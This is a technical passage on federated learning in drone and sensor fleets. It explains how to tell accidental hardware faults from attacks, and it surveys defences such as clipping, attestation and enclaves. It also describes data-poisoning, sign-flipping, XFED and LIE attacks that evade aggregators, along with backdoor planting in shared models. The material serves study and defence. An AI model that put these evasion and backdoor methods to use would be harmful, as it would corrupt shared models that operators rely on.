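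An attacker can still do harm within the cap. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed an attack in which a malicious device trains its copy of the model to make more mistakes, then scales the update to exactly the permitted length. Poisoned data alone could also produce harmful updates that passed the cap, but only when the attacker held a large share of the devices, such as 10%, which is one drone in a fleet of ten.

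A flipped bit can also turn an ordinary value into infinity, as happens when the top exponent bit of 1.0 flips. Capping the update would then multiply infinity by a scaling factor of zero, giving an invalid number that would spread to the shared model. The server therefore has to reject updates with infinite or invalid values before it caps the rest.

Capping an update's length shrinks a large but finite error without removing it. Suppose an update changes a million parameters by 0.001 each, which gives it a length of 1, and the cap is also 1. If a bit flip makes one value enormous, capping shrinks the other 999,999 changes to almost nothing and leaves that value at about 1. Averaged over ten drones, the parameter moves by about 0.1, a hundred times its usual change. Capping each parameter separately would prevent this.

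Choosing $\tau$ is a problem similar to guessing the number of corrupted devices. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, found that a fixed cap improves protection against some attacks but leaves it unchanged or even weakens it against others. They studied caps applied before a robust aggregator, so the results may differ for a plain mean. In both cases, though, gradients shrink during training, so a cap that suits the first round may be far too loose by the hundredth.

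A server that caps updates is no longer strictly using ordinary averaging, because it limits the influence of outlying updates. It also has to measure each update separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. Devices could cap their own updates before encrypting them. A drone with a blurred lens would do this correctly, but a hijacked drone could skip the step.

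## The case for establishing the source before responding

An aggregator can limit the harm a corrupted drone does to the shared model, but it doesn't repair the drone. Somebody still has to clean a dirty lens or find out who took over the flight computer. Supporters of diagnosis argue that the operator should establish the source of the corruption before responding, because a fix for one source can be useless or harmful for another.

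| Source | Suitable response | What a wrong diagnosis costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Clean it, and keep the existing images at a lower weight | If the operator suspects an attack, the fleet loses a drone and its images |
| Drifting calibration | Recalibrate, and correct stored images by the measured error | Cleaning the lens changes nothing, and the error keeps growing |
| Failing memory chip | Replace it | Restarting the drone hides the fault until the next flip |
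| Hijacked drone | Isolate it, revoke its credentials and search for others like it | A routine repair returns it to the fleet with the attacker still in control |

An attacker who has a device's cryptographic key can impersonate it completely, as Zhang, Yu and Ning (2005) noted in a study of compromised sensors. Recovering a stolen drone is therefore not enough, because the thief may have copied the key and could keep sending updates in the drone's name from a laptop. Other drones may also have the flaw that let the attacker in. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) presents a system that looks for compromised devices after an attack by scoring each device's influence and grouping devices with similar scores. If the cause is a dirty lens instead, only the drones that flew through the same dust need checking.

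Operators of industrial plants already respond very differently to faults and attacks. For *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 researchers and engineers working with industrial control systems, including some at steel and water plants. A suspected fault usually leads to maintenance while the plant keeps running, and if the fault is serious, operators use spare parts or a backup line. A suspected attack can shut the plant down for hours. Eighteen of the 19 interviewees had no way to tell faults from attacks.

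The sample is small, and Ahmed and colleagues were arguing for more research on the problem, but their data show why it is hard. In a test water network, a statistical detector could not distinguish pressure readings during a simulated leakage attack from those during a similar fault.

### A month of readings from an island

In *An Approach for Detecting and Distinguishing Errors versus Attacks in Sensor Networks* (2006), Basile, Gupta and colleagues argued that detecting corrupted readings protects a sensor network's conclusions, but that choosing the correct recovery also requires knowing whether an error or an attack caused the corruption. They demonstrated their method on a month of readings from small wireless sensors on Great Duck Island, off the coast of Maine.

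The method relies on hidden Markov models, which have states that nobody observes directly, such as the true temperature at a site. Each model includes the probability of moving between any two states and the probability of each possible reading in each state. Basile and colleagues fitted such models to the normal behaviour of the environment and to the corrupted data, then worked out the type of error or attack from the structure of the models.

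A closely similar test for faults alone shows what "structure" can mean here. Warriach, Aiello and Tei (2012), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Identifying and Classifying Faults*, applied it to 15 days of readings from a laboratory building:

1. The base station sorts the temperature readings into a few typical states, such as 13, 17, 19, 22 and 24 °C.
2. For each hour, it takes the state that the most readings support as the true one.
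3. For each suspect sensor, it builds a table of how often each true state coincides with each reported state.
4. It looks for the pattern that a known fault would leave in the table.

A stuck sensor reports the same value whatever the true state. One sensor reported 122 °C at least 97% of the time in each of the five main states. A miscalibrated sensor reports a different wrong value for each true state. If the true temperatures are 10, 20 and 30 and the sensor reports 15, 25 and 35, the difference is constant and the fault is an offset. If it reports 12, 24 and 36, the ratio is constant and the fault is in the gain. A weak battery can make a sensor report two different values for the same true state. After researchers fitted run-down batteries, one sensor reported a true 19 °C correctly 31% of the time and as 122 °C the other 69%.

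All these faults leave a simple relationship between the true value and the sensor's reading. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) states the general principle that faults follow the laws of physics, while an attacker designs the corruption and need not imitate physical wear. Few ordinary faults could explain the readings of a sensor that is accurate except when the temperature approaches an alarm threshold.

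An attacker can also imitate wear. Adding five degrees to every reading produces exactly the same table as an offset fault. Step 2 has a weakness too, because it treats the largest group of readings as the truth. If attackers control that group, Step 2 treats the honest sensors as faulty, as a robust aggregator would.

This kind of test is harder to apply to drones. Neighbouring thermometers measure nearly the same quantity, and their readings fall into a handful of states. Aerial photographs have neither property, and the server never receives them. A fleet could apply the test to simple measurements that the drones report alongside their updates, such as average brightness or sharpness, but not to the training images themselves.

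### Allowing each sensor a few mistakes

Most working sensors are sometimes wrong. A satellite receiver loses its signal in a tunnel, and a wheel sensor overstates a robot's speed when the wheel slips. In *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (2015), Park, Ivanov and colleagues criticised detectors that treat every such error as an attack, and instead allowed each sensor a limited number of errors.

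Suppose several sensors measure the same quantity. Sensor $i$ has an error bound $\varepsilon_i$, and a reading counts as faulty if it misses the true value by more than that. The sensor may produce at most $e_i$ faulty readings in any $w_i$ consecutive rounds. The detector doesn't know the true value, so it compares sensors in pairs:

1. If two readings satisfy $|y_i - y_j| > \varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_j$, no true value can lie within both error bounds, so at least one reading is faulty.
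2. The detector counts these disagreements over the shorter of the two sensors' windows. If the count exceeds $e_i + e_j$, at least one of the pair has used up more than its allowance, and the detector reports an attack.
3. If at most $a$ sensors are under attack and one sensor is in more than $a$ such pairs, that sensor must be an attacked one. Otherwise all its partners would be, which would make too many.

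In an invented example, a robot moving at about 1 metre per second has three speed sensors. Each should be accurate to within 0.2 metres per second, but is allowed one mistake in five rounds. Two sensors therefore disagree when their readings differ by more than 0.4 metres per second. Three disagreements between the same pair in five rounds are too many, because the pair is allowed only two mistakes in total.

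| Round | Left wheel | Right wheel | Satellite receiver | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | left–satellite, right–satellite |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | left–right, left–satellite |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 | left–satellite, right–satellite |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | left–satellite, right–satellite |

The right wheel slips in round 3, which is within its allowance. By round 4, the left wheel and the satellite receiver have disagreed three times, so one of them must be corrupted. By round 5, the right wheel and the receiver have also disagreed three times. If at most one sensor is under attack, it must be the receiver. A detector without an allowance would have flagged the receiver in round 2. In round 3 it would have flagged the left wheel, the only sensor with a correct reading, because the other two agreed with each other.

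Park and colleagues tested the idea on a wheeled robot called the LandShark. They set the allowances from four minutes of driving over grass, asphalt and snow, then added false values to one sensor's readings from 17 further runs. The table gives the percentage of checks that raised an alarm. The robot took ten readings per second, so a window of 50 readings lasts five seconds.

| Detector | No attack | Constant error | Random error | Attack designed to stay hidden |
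|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, no allowance | 0.06 | 62.7 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Window of 10 | 0.64 | 99.7 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Window of 50 | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 0 |
| Window of 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Longer windows reduced false alarms and caught more of the crude attacks, with a small delay. Every version failed against the last attack, in which the attacker could see the other sensors' readings and chose false values that made the robot as uncertain as possible about its speed without standing out.

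The allowance also separates brief corruption from lasting corruption, but that is not quite the same as separating accident from intent. Park and colleagues deliberately classed permanent faults with attacks because the robot should stop using the sensor in either case. That makes sense for steering a vehicle, but a drone fleet that followed the same rule would treat a drone with a scratched lens as if it had been hijacked.

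Allowances also have to suit the equipment and the site. In *Sensor Faults*, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan examined four sets of readings from real sensor networks. Less than 0.01% of readings were faulty in one six-month set, but close to 20% were in a three-month set. An allowance large enough for the second network would give an attacker in the first a lot of room to corrupt readings.

### Finding where the disturbance enters

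Faults and attacks may enter a machine at different points and so push it in different directions. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, turned this into a formal test. Let $\eta$ be the unexplained disturbance to the machine's state. An attacker who tampers with the control signal can only produce disturbances of the form $B\alpha$, and a known fault can only produce disturbances of the form $Ef$. The test subtracts the distance to the possible faults from the distance to the possible attacks:

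$$M(\eta) = \operatorname{dist}(\eta, \text{attacks}) - \operatorname{dist}(\eta, \text{faults}).$$

A positive $M$ indicates a fault, and a negative $M$ indicates an attack. In their simulated machine, attacks change two quantities in the ratio 3 to 2, and faults change them in the ratio 2 to 5. A disturbance of $(4, 9)$ lies 5.27 from the line of attacks and 0.37 from the line of faults, so $M$ is 4.90, which indicates a fault. The test assumes that a fault and an attack never occur together and that the attacker hasn't also altered the measurements.

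If an attack can produce the same disturbance as a fault, $M$ is zero and the test is inconclusive. Roy and Dey call this a fault-mimicking attack. Cameras are especially vulnerable because someone who can rewrite every pixel can reproduce any picture that a dirty lens could take. The distance to the possible attacks is then always zero, so $M$ can never be positive. A picture that no fault could explain would still suggest tampering, but the test could never show that a disturbance was accidental.

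An operator can get more evidence by checking both ends of a radio link. In *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) put one detector at the controller and another on the machine. The first checks whether the readings that arrive fit the commands the controller sent, and the second checks whether the commands that arrive fit the readings the machine sent. A broken motor triggers the controller's detector but not the machine's. An attacker who alters traffic in both directions can evade the controller's detector but would find it hard to evade both. The method worked in simulation, but an attacker who hijacked a drone would control one of the detectors.

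### Checking the camera

Systems such as *ASMR* (2025) look for malfunctioning devices using only the updates they send. The devices can supply more direct evidence, such as their pictures.

A blur measure calculates how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. It can run on the drone and uses little power. A low score suggests a problem with the optics or with motion, rather than with the labels or the memory. But images of calm water and fog also score low, even through a perfect lens, and static raises the score of a bad picture. The measure also doesn't distinguish accidental vibration from vibration that an attacker causes with sound.

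Calibration targets help keep sensor faults from being confused with terrain. The drone photographs a printed pattern on its landing pad before and after each flight, and software compares the photograph with the known original, which provides the true values. Dirt usually shows up as a fixed patch, defocus as softer edges and calibration drift as a shift in colour or brightness. Sharma and colleagues say that detecting calibration errors without true values or a model of expected behaviour is an open problem, because the faulty readings can still follow a normal daily pattern.

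Photographing a target on the ground won't reveal faults that occur only in flight, such as vibration or condensation at altitude. A hijacked drone could also recognise the pattern and submit an old photograph of it. Displaying a new random pattern each time would prevent simple replays, but the attacker could still submit a genuine photograph from the pad and alter the training images later.

A drone can check its memory for damage by writing known values and reading them back, and its image sensor by reading the pixels that the manufacturer shields from light. Repeated errors at the same memory address suggest a failing chip. A later test won't detect that a particle or a deliberate RowHammer attack flipped a bit, because neither damages the chip. The test also depends on reliable software to report its result.

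### Records and neighbours

Maintenance logs can link corruption to events that may have caused it. If a drone's images deteriorated after a hard landing, the lens may have shifted. If ten drones deteriorated after the same software release, a bug is more likely than ten bad lenses. A log can also show when someone could have tampered with a drone, such as an hour when nobody knew where it was. Missing or false entries make this evidence unreliable, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that skilled attackers may hide among frequent routine maintenance checks.

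Other instruments on the drone help narrow down which part is faulty. *Online Monitoring of Sensor Calibration Status to Support Condition-Based Maintenance* does this in a factory by first removing the periods when the production equipment was malfunctioning, so that the remaining errors belong to the sensors. Before judging the lens, a drone operator could similarly set aside pictures from flights when the camera mount was failing.

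Timing is a weak clue to whether corrupted data comes from a fault or an attack. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that faults tend to be sudden and brief, whereas attackers stay long enough to do damage, but calibration drift is a fault that lasts for months. *QUADFormer* (2024) notes that an attacker's occasional false readings on a drone can pass for ordinary sensor errors. A slowly growing false offset can also escape notice until it is large enough to affect the drone's estimate of its own position or motion, according to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025).

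Comparing reports from neighbouring drones can help when they photograph the same ground. If two drones agree about a field and a third reports something different, the third probably has a bad camera or false data. If all three report something unusual, the field is probably unusual. The comparison protects drones over rare terrain from wrongful suspicion, if at least one other drone has been there. It does little to show whether a drone that disagrees is faulty or malicious.

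The comparison works best when faults are independent. Sharma and colleagues found no correlation in space or time among the faults in their four networks, which supports assuming independence for worn-out electronics. But a dust storm can degrade the images from every camera in an area at once. Attackers can also coordinate several devices to report the same false scene. Illiano (2018) emphasises this danger in *Ensuring the resilience of wireless sensor networks to malicious data injections*.

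Devices can also monitor their neighbours' behaviour on the network. In Bagchi, Khalil and Nita-Rotaru's *DICAS* (2005), they do this to detect, diagnose and isolate devices that attack the network's control messages. Such an attack is better evidence of intent than a blurred picture, but an attacker who only alters training images does not need to interfere with those messages.

### Attestation and trusted hardware

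A hijacked drone can lie about its blur scores, its self-tests and its logs. Remote attestation checks whether the drone is running approved software, without taking the software's word for it. *A TPM-enabled Remote Attestation Protocol* gives each sensor a trusted platform module, a small cryptographic chip, which lets other devices verify its firmware. Attestation with such a chip typically works as follows:

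1. As the device starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each program before running it, and the chip records the fingerprints.
2. The server sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with a key that never leaves the chip.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. The random number shows that the reply isn't a recording.

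A mismatched fingerprint points to altered software rather than a dirty lens. It doesn't prove an attack, because a bit flip in the stored firmware also changes the fingerprint. Reinstalling the software helps to distinguish the two. A match is even weaker evidence, since an attacker may exploit a flaw in approved software after it has started. The bug that inverts every image would also produce a match if it were part of the approved release.

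Attestation verifies a device's software but not its sensor data. An attacker can tape over a camera's lens or project a false object into it without changing any code. The same is true of disturbing a motion sensor with sound, an attack that *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) mentions. An attested drone will then train correctly on false data. Attestation can therefore make it much harder to send arbitrary messages, one of the two threat models, but it leaves the other, data poisoning, possible.

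Each attestation also uses power. *Unity is strength!* (Illiano, Steiner and Lupu, 2017) compares attestation with inspecting the sensors' readings, which uses less power but detects fewer compromised devices, and presents three ways to combine the two. In analysis and simulation, the combinations detected 96–99% of compromised devices, close to attestation alone, and added only 1–10% to power consumption. Those results come from networks of simple sensors, whose readings are far easier for a server to inspect than a drone's images.

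Trusted hardware can also help with devices that are faulty but honest. Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, put it at the server rather than on the devices. Their system, DiverseFL, uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the server's administrator cannot look into:

1. Before training, each device sends the enclave a small sample of its data, with the same mix of labels as the full set.
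2. In each round, the enclave trains on that sample and obtains a guiding update for the device.
3. It compares the device's real update with the guiding one and discards the real update if the two diverge.
4. It combines the remaining updates and releases only the result.

DiverseFL checks each device's update against a sample of that device's own data rather than against other devices' updates. A drone over rare terrain is therefore not suspect just because it differs from the rest, and the method doesn't need most devices to be sound. It also keeps individual updates private, which ordinary robust aggregation cannot do. In the experiments, samples of 1–3% of the data were enough. Accuracy improved by up to 39 percentage points over earlier defences and came close to that of an ideal server that knew which devices were faulty. One enclave could serve up to 316 devices.

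DiverseFL distinguishes a computing failure from unusual data, but it depends on a clean sample of the device's data. If a drone's lens was already dirty when it took the sample, the guiding update computed from that sample contains the same error as the drone's own update, so the two agree. If the drone later moves from farmland to a harbour, an honest update may no longer match the guiding one. A malicious device could also send a false sample and then train on similar false data. Prakash and colleagues exclude that case because they have in mind participants such as accredited hospitals that have signed agreements to follow the protocol.

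### When to keep a suspect drone

None of this evidence is certain, so the operator has to decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose that keeping a suspect drone gains 1 if it is merely faulty and loses 20 if it is malicious, while excluding it gains and loses nothing. If $p$ is the chance that it is malicious, keeping it has an expected value of

$$(1-p)\times 1 - p\times 20 = 1-21p.$$

The operator should keep the drone only while $p$ is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. In general, the limit is $g/(g+L)$, where $g$ is the gain and $L$ is the loss. Keeping noisy devices does bring a gain, since Li and colleagues lost accuracy when they excluded them instead of giving them a small weight, but its size depends on how much the fleet needs that drone's images.

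Now suppose that one suspect in ten is malicious. Without further evidence, the operator should exclude them all, because keeping them would lose 1.1 per drone on average. Suppose also that an attestation check fails for 90% of malicious drones and 2% of faulty ones. A drone that fails is malicious with a probability of 83%, so the operator excludes it. For a drone that passes, the probability is

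$$\frac{0.1\times 0.1}{0.1\times 0.1 + 0.9\times 0.98} = 1.1\%,$$

which is low enough to keep it. The average gain per suspect rises from 0 to 0.68. An imperfect check can therefore be worth having if it moves enough drones across the limit.

The assumption that one in ten suspect drones is malicious matters as much as the quality of the check. If half were malicious, a drone that passed the check would still have a 9% chance of being malicious, and the operator should exclude it. Few fleets have enough confirmed attacks to estimate the proportion well.

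### How an attacker can exploit the diagnosis

Supporters of worst-case defences reply that diagnosis gives attackers another step to exploit. The calculation above assumes that malicious drones pass the check 10% of the time. If attackers learn to pass it with probability $q$, the average gain becomes $0.882 - 2q$, which is negative once $q$ exceeds 44%. If they always pass, the operator loses about 1.1 per suspect, whereas excluding every suspect would lose nothing.

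Attackers have good reason to imitate faults, because a device diagnosed as faulty is treated more leniently than one diagnosed as malicious. Illiano and Lupu (2015), in *Detecting Malicious Data Injections in Wireless Sensor Networks*, note that compromised sensors can imitate plausible failures, and that detection is particularly difficult when several do so together. An attacker might make a drone send slightly blurred images, so that a technician cleans its lens and returns it to the fleet without suspecting an attack.

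An adversary can also make healthy equipment appear faulty, as *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) observes. If an operator revokes devices' credentials on suspicion alone, an attacker could forge signs of tampering on sound drones and get them removed from the fleet without ever controlling them.

*Secure Safety Filter* illustrates the alternative, in which a drone's controller can act without first identifying the cause of a problem. The controller doesn't assume in advance that any sensor can be trusted, and a test on a real aircraft showed that the drone could stay safe during a sensor attack. Speed also favors this approach, since a server may combine updates every few minutes, while a technician may need days to inspect a drone.

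Defenders of diagnosis can accept a worst-case aggregator as a safeguard during that wait. Suppose the server caps each update so that a malicious drone does 4 units of harm instead of 20, while a faulty drone, whose smaller errors pass under the cap, still contributes 1 unit of benefit. Keeping a suspect is then worthwhile if the chance that it is malicious is below 1 in 5, rather than 1 in 21. If one suspect in ten is malicious, the attestation check gives an average gain of 0.84 units when it works as expected and 0.48 when every attacker passes it.

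Sterne, Balenson and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating intrusion detection and fault localization in MANETs*, made a related proposal for mobile radio networks. They argued that systems for detecting intruders and systems for finding broken links should share evidence, because each can misclassify the problems the other is designed to find. In a drone fleet, the maintenance crew may be the first to notice that a lens assumed to be dirty is clean, and that the bad data may therefore have another cause.

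## How much damage hardware faults and deliberate tampering do

Avent and colleagues expected accidents to do less damage than attacks. Tests mostly support this, but the two overlap a lot in severity. For example, a burst of bit flips in the server's memory can undo a whole fleet's training, while deliberate mislabeling of images by one device may have almost no effect.

### Bit flips while a fleet learns to navigate

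In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) flipped random bits while simulated robots and drones learned to navigate by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Each device shared its policy, a small network that chooses the next action, with a server.

The simpler task had 12 agents, each in its own maze of 10 by 10 cells. An agent could see only the four cells around it. It gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for hitting an obstacle. It also gained a tenth of a point for moving closer to the goal and lost a tenth for moving further away. Wan and colleagues scored the fleet by the share of attempts that reached the goal, and repeated each test 1,000 times.

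After each episode, the server sent agent $i$ a blend of its own policy $\theta_i$ and those of the other agents:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j .$$

As training went on, $\alpha$ moved towards $1/n$, so the agents converged on a single policy.

The tests started with single bit flips and went on to higher bit error rates (the share of bits flipped). Wan and colleagues cite rates above 1 in 100 for memory running at low voltage and for weak radio links. Radiation alone rarely causes rates near that. According to *Safe-NEureka* (2026), memory in geostationary orbit has about $4.66\times10^{-9}$ flips per bit per day in quiet conditions. At that rate, 1% of the bits would take almost 6,000 years to flip, although an extreme solar storm could flip that many in a day. The ground-level rate that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite is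 about 40 times lower than the quiet orbital rate. The high error rates in the tests therefore represent a drone that undervolts its memory to save power, or one with a bad link, better than one exposed to cosmic rays.

Early faults at low error rates had no effect, because the agents had time to replace the damaged values through further learning. Later faults at higher rates destroyed a nearly finished policy, but more training after a fault in episode 900 brought the success rate back above 96%. A few bit flips sometimes improved the success rate slightly, which Wan and colleagues attribute to small random changes that help a policy generalise.

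### Where a flip does the most harm

Faults in the server do more damage than faults in one agent. With 12 agents and $\alpha = 1/12$, blending shrinks an error in one agent's policy to a twelfth of its size, and the other agents' next policies help correct it. But an error in the policy the server sends out reaches all 12 agents at full size.

Flips from 0 to 1 did more damage than flips from 1 to 0. Most of a policy's weights are close to zero, so the bits that stand for large values are usually 0. For example, if seven bits store the size of a weight, a weight of 5 is stored as 0000101. Flipping the first bit to 1 changes the weight to 69, while flipping either of the existing 1s to 0 changes it to 1 or 4.

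The number format matters for the same reason. Wan and colleagues compared three 16-bit formats on drones that had finished training. The most fragile format used ten bits for the whole-number part of each weight, so flipping a single bit could add as much as 512. The sturdiest used four, which limited the increase to 8.

A fleet coped with faults better than an agent that trained alone, even when the fault was in the server. Policies trained on many mazes also separated good actions from bad ones more clearly. The standard deviation across actions was 0.255 for one agent, 0.405 for four and 0.504 for twelve. When the best action is well ahead of the others, an error has to be larger to change the choice.

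In the harder task, four simulated drones steered by camera and tried to avoid obstacles for as long as possible. They had already learned offline and were fine-tuning in flight when the flips occurred. As in the easier task, late faults, high error rates and server faults shortened the distance flown before a crash, and larger fleets were less affected. Communicating a third as often late in training cut total traffic by 23.3%. It also made server faults less harmful but drone faults more harmful, because a faulty drone had to wait longer for a correct policy.

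### Repair by checkpoints and range checks

Wan and colleagues proposed separate repairs for faults during training and faults during use. During training, the server saves a copy of its policy (a checkpoint) every five communication rounds. If an agent's reward falls by more than 25% for 50 episodes in a row (200 for drones), the server treats this as a fault. If only one agent is affected, the server sends that agent the saved policy. If more than half are affected, the server restores its own policy from the checkpoint.

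With this repair, the success rate in the mazes stayed above 96% and the drones flew more than 712 metres before crashing, close to the results without faults. If the agents report after every episode, the server will overwrite its checkpoint about ten times before 50 bad episodes have passed, a problem the description leaves open. To avoid this, the server must stop saving as soon as rewards begin to fall.

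After training, each device records the range of weights in every layer, adds a 10% margin, and then skips any calculation that involves a weight outside that range. Under faults, this multiplied the success rate in the mazes by 3.3 and the flight distance by 1.4. The often-quoted figure of 3.3 therefore applies to faults in a finished policy, not to faults during learning.

The scheme added less than 2.7% to running time. The usual alternative, triplicating the hardware and taking a majority vote, adds weight and uses more power. Compared with the scheme, it reduced safe flight distance by 9.3% on a larger simulated drone and by 87.8% on a small DJI Spark. However, the scheme is designed for accidental faults, and an attacker can evade it by reporting false rewards or keeping every model weight within the normal range.

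### Faults in real hardware

Physical tests of faults during learning are rarer. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) exposed a small chip that can keep learning as it works to a neutron beam while it classified handwritten digits. In 20-minute runs, accuracy stayed at about 82% whether learning was on or off. In six four-hour runs with learning on, accuracy dropped sharply twice.

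Those two drops are hard to explain by flips in the stored weights, because the measured rate was only about three relevant flips an hour, or 12 in a run, out of 10,240 bits. Nijsink and colleagues suspect that the beam also disturbed parts of the chip that their fault model left out. In simulations of longer exposure, continued learning partly repaired flipped weights. This learning needed 21% more logic on the chip, while keeping three copies of the memory would have tripled its size. The chip trained alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much averaging across devices would have helped.

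Devices can also learn to work around a fault with a stable pattern. *BERRY* (2023) trained drone policies on hardware whose low voltage caused steady bit errors. At 70% of the normal minimum voltage, the drones completed 82.4% of their missions, and longer training raised this to 84.8%. This approach is not suited to a random burst of errors late in training.

The best measurements from machines that had failed in service come from data centres. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they made silent calculation errors. Most of the errors were small, but the models still ended up with different weights from models trained on healthy machines, and some runs had sudden jumps in loss. *TrainSDC* (2026) explains that the largest immediate error is not necessarily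 the most harmful, because some errors fade while others bias later updates. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that repeating the last training step after a suspicious update could prevent most of the harm. A drone could also repeat the step if it still had the batch of images used for it.

Many faults only remove a contribution from training. *AuditFL* (2026) compared devices that dropped out, updates that failed validity checks and updates that the server couldn't retrieve, at failure rates of up to 50%. All three had similar effects because the server left the update out in each case. Leaving out a damaged update isn't always best, though. In *Free Privacy Protection for Wireless Federated Learning* (2025), a system that kept updates with radio errors learned better than one that discarded them, although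 the two also used different kinds of privacy noise.

### False labels

The damage from label flipping ranges from severe to almost none. In the master's thesis *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles*, Ben Chaabene (2026) built a federation of three camera-equipped model cars. One car relabelled one class of images as another, such as red traffic lights as green. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 73.9% when the malicious car's availability, a measure of how regularly it took part, was 0.9. With an availability of 0.7, accuracy was 82.3%.

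These figures call for some caution because accuracy on the attacked class fell by 17.3 points, less than the 19.8-point fall in overall accuracy. The other classes must therefore have lost more accuracy, on average, than the attacked one. That would be strange for a targeted attack, and the thesis doesn't explain it.

In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), by contrast, two malicious devices with 9.8% of the total weight relabelled 31 circles as donuts, and the model mistook only 0.6% of test circles for donuts. Those 31 pictures were only 2.2% of the circles in the training data. The attack worked only when it relabelled most of the circles. Circles made up a tenth of the test images, and in one such case overall accuracy fell to 87.9%, about what a model would score if it got nearly every circle wrong.

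This may explain why earlier results conflict. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites both a 25% drop in accuracy from label flipping and a finding that averaging can dilute the attack until it is ineffective. One car in three may hold a large part of a class, while two devices among many usually hold little of it. In a test with many attackers, where 40% of devices flipped every label, a new defence called *AntiFLipper* (2025) reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.2% for the best earlier defence.

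False data from a few devices can badly damage a model trained across a small sensor network. In *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) used recordings from Raspberry Pi radio sensors to simulate 12 devices learning to recognise normal behaviour. One malicious device trained on recordings of an attack as if they were normal. Under plain averaging, that one device brought the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, below 70%, and four such devices made the model useless.

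### Reversed and slightly shifted updates

A device can reverse the sign of every number in its update, an attack that *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) calls sign flipping. If a share $\delta$ of the devices do this and all the honest updates equal $g$, the mean becomes

$$(1-\delta)g - \delta g = (1-2\delta)g .$$

When a fifth of the devices are malicious, the model still moves in the right direction, but only 60% as far. Training reverses when the malicious share passes one half. This is consistent with the FL-OA test, where plain averaging collapsed when most devices reversed half their parameters.

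A more carefully sized attack needs far fewer devices. In *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), each malicious device trains honestly and then adds a push in the opposite direction, small enough to pass for normal variation. The devices don't communicate with one another and don't know which aggregator the server uses. Mouri and colleagues have in mind malware that infects many phones and acts independently on each.

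The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 10 of 50 devices are malicious and data is spread evenly. The last column shows results for LIE ("little is enough"), an older attack in which the attackers share information and send the same small shift away from the honest average. FLTrust is the defence in which the server trains on its own clean data.

| Aggregator | No attack | XFED (no communication) | LIE (coordinated small shift) |
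|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.5 | 10.0 | 47.6 |
| Median | 82.4 | 56.3 | 63.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4 | 29.2 | 41.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6 | 59.6 | 59.1 |
| FLTrust | 80.2 | 71.4 | 71.5 |

Under plain averaging, XFED reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing among ten classes. The median and Multi-Krum prevented much of the damage, and FLTrust prevented most of it. On MNIST, an attack by only 5% of devices broke five more elaborate defences. The damage from LIE varied far more between tasks. Under plain averaging, it lowered accuracy by 39 points on CIFAR-10 but only 5 on MNIST.

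Mouri and colleagues conclude, contrary to Shejwalkar and colleagues, that plain averaging isn't enough to protect real systems. But Mouri and colleagues assume that 20% of devices send crafted updates, which is 2,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. XFED's lead over older attacks is also less certain than it looks, because several results for those attacks are identical in two different test setups, which suggests a copying error.

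### Backdoors

An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little access. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), one malicious device out of 200 took part in every tenth round. The model learned to respond to a hidden trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of an unattacked model.

Honest devices do little to counteract a backdoor because their images don't contain the trigger. A few circles mislabelled as donuts had so little effect because honest devices also had correctly labelled circles. *Federated Art Chase* also found that its backdoor and label-flipping attacks behaved differently.

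Vehicles that learn to drive by trial and error are also vulnerable to tampering. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hidden policies that take over only under specific conditions, and attacks in which each vehicle looks harmless but their combined actions degrade the system. Sharing models can still be safer than learning alone. In *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025), vehicles that exchanged models resisted backdoors better than a vehicle that trained only on its own poisoned data.

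### Damage at the moment of use

A model can also fail in use even if nothing corrupted its training. *LYRA* (He, Furutanpey and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for updating the vision models on drones, reports that simulated fog cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 92.1% to 47.4% at the mildest of five levels. The test used small photographs from CIFAR-10-C, not drone footage, and the drop is surprisingly steep for light fog.

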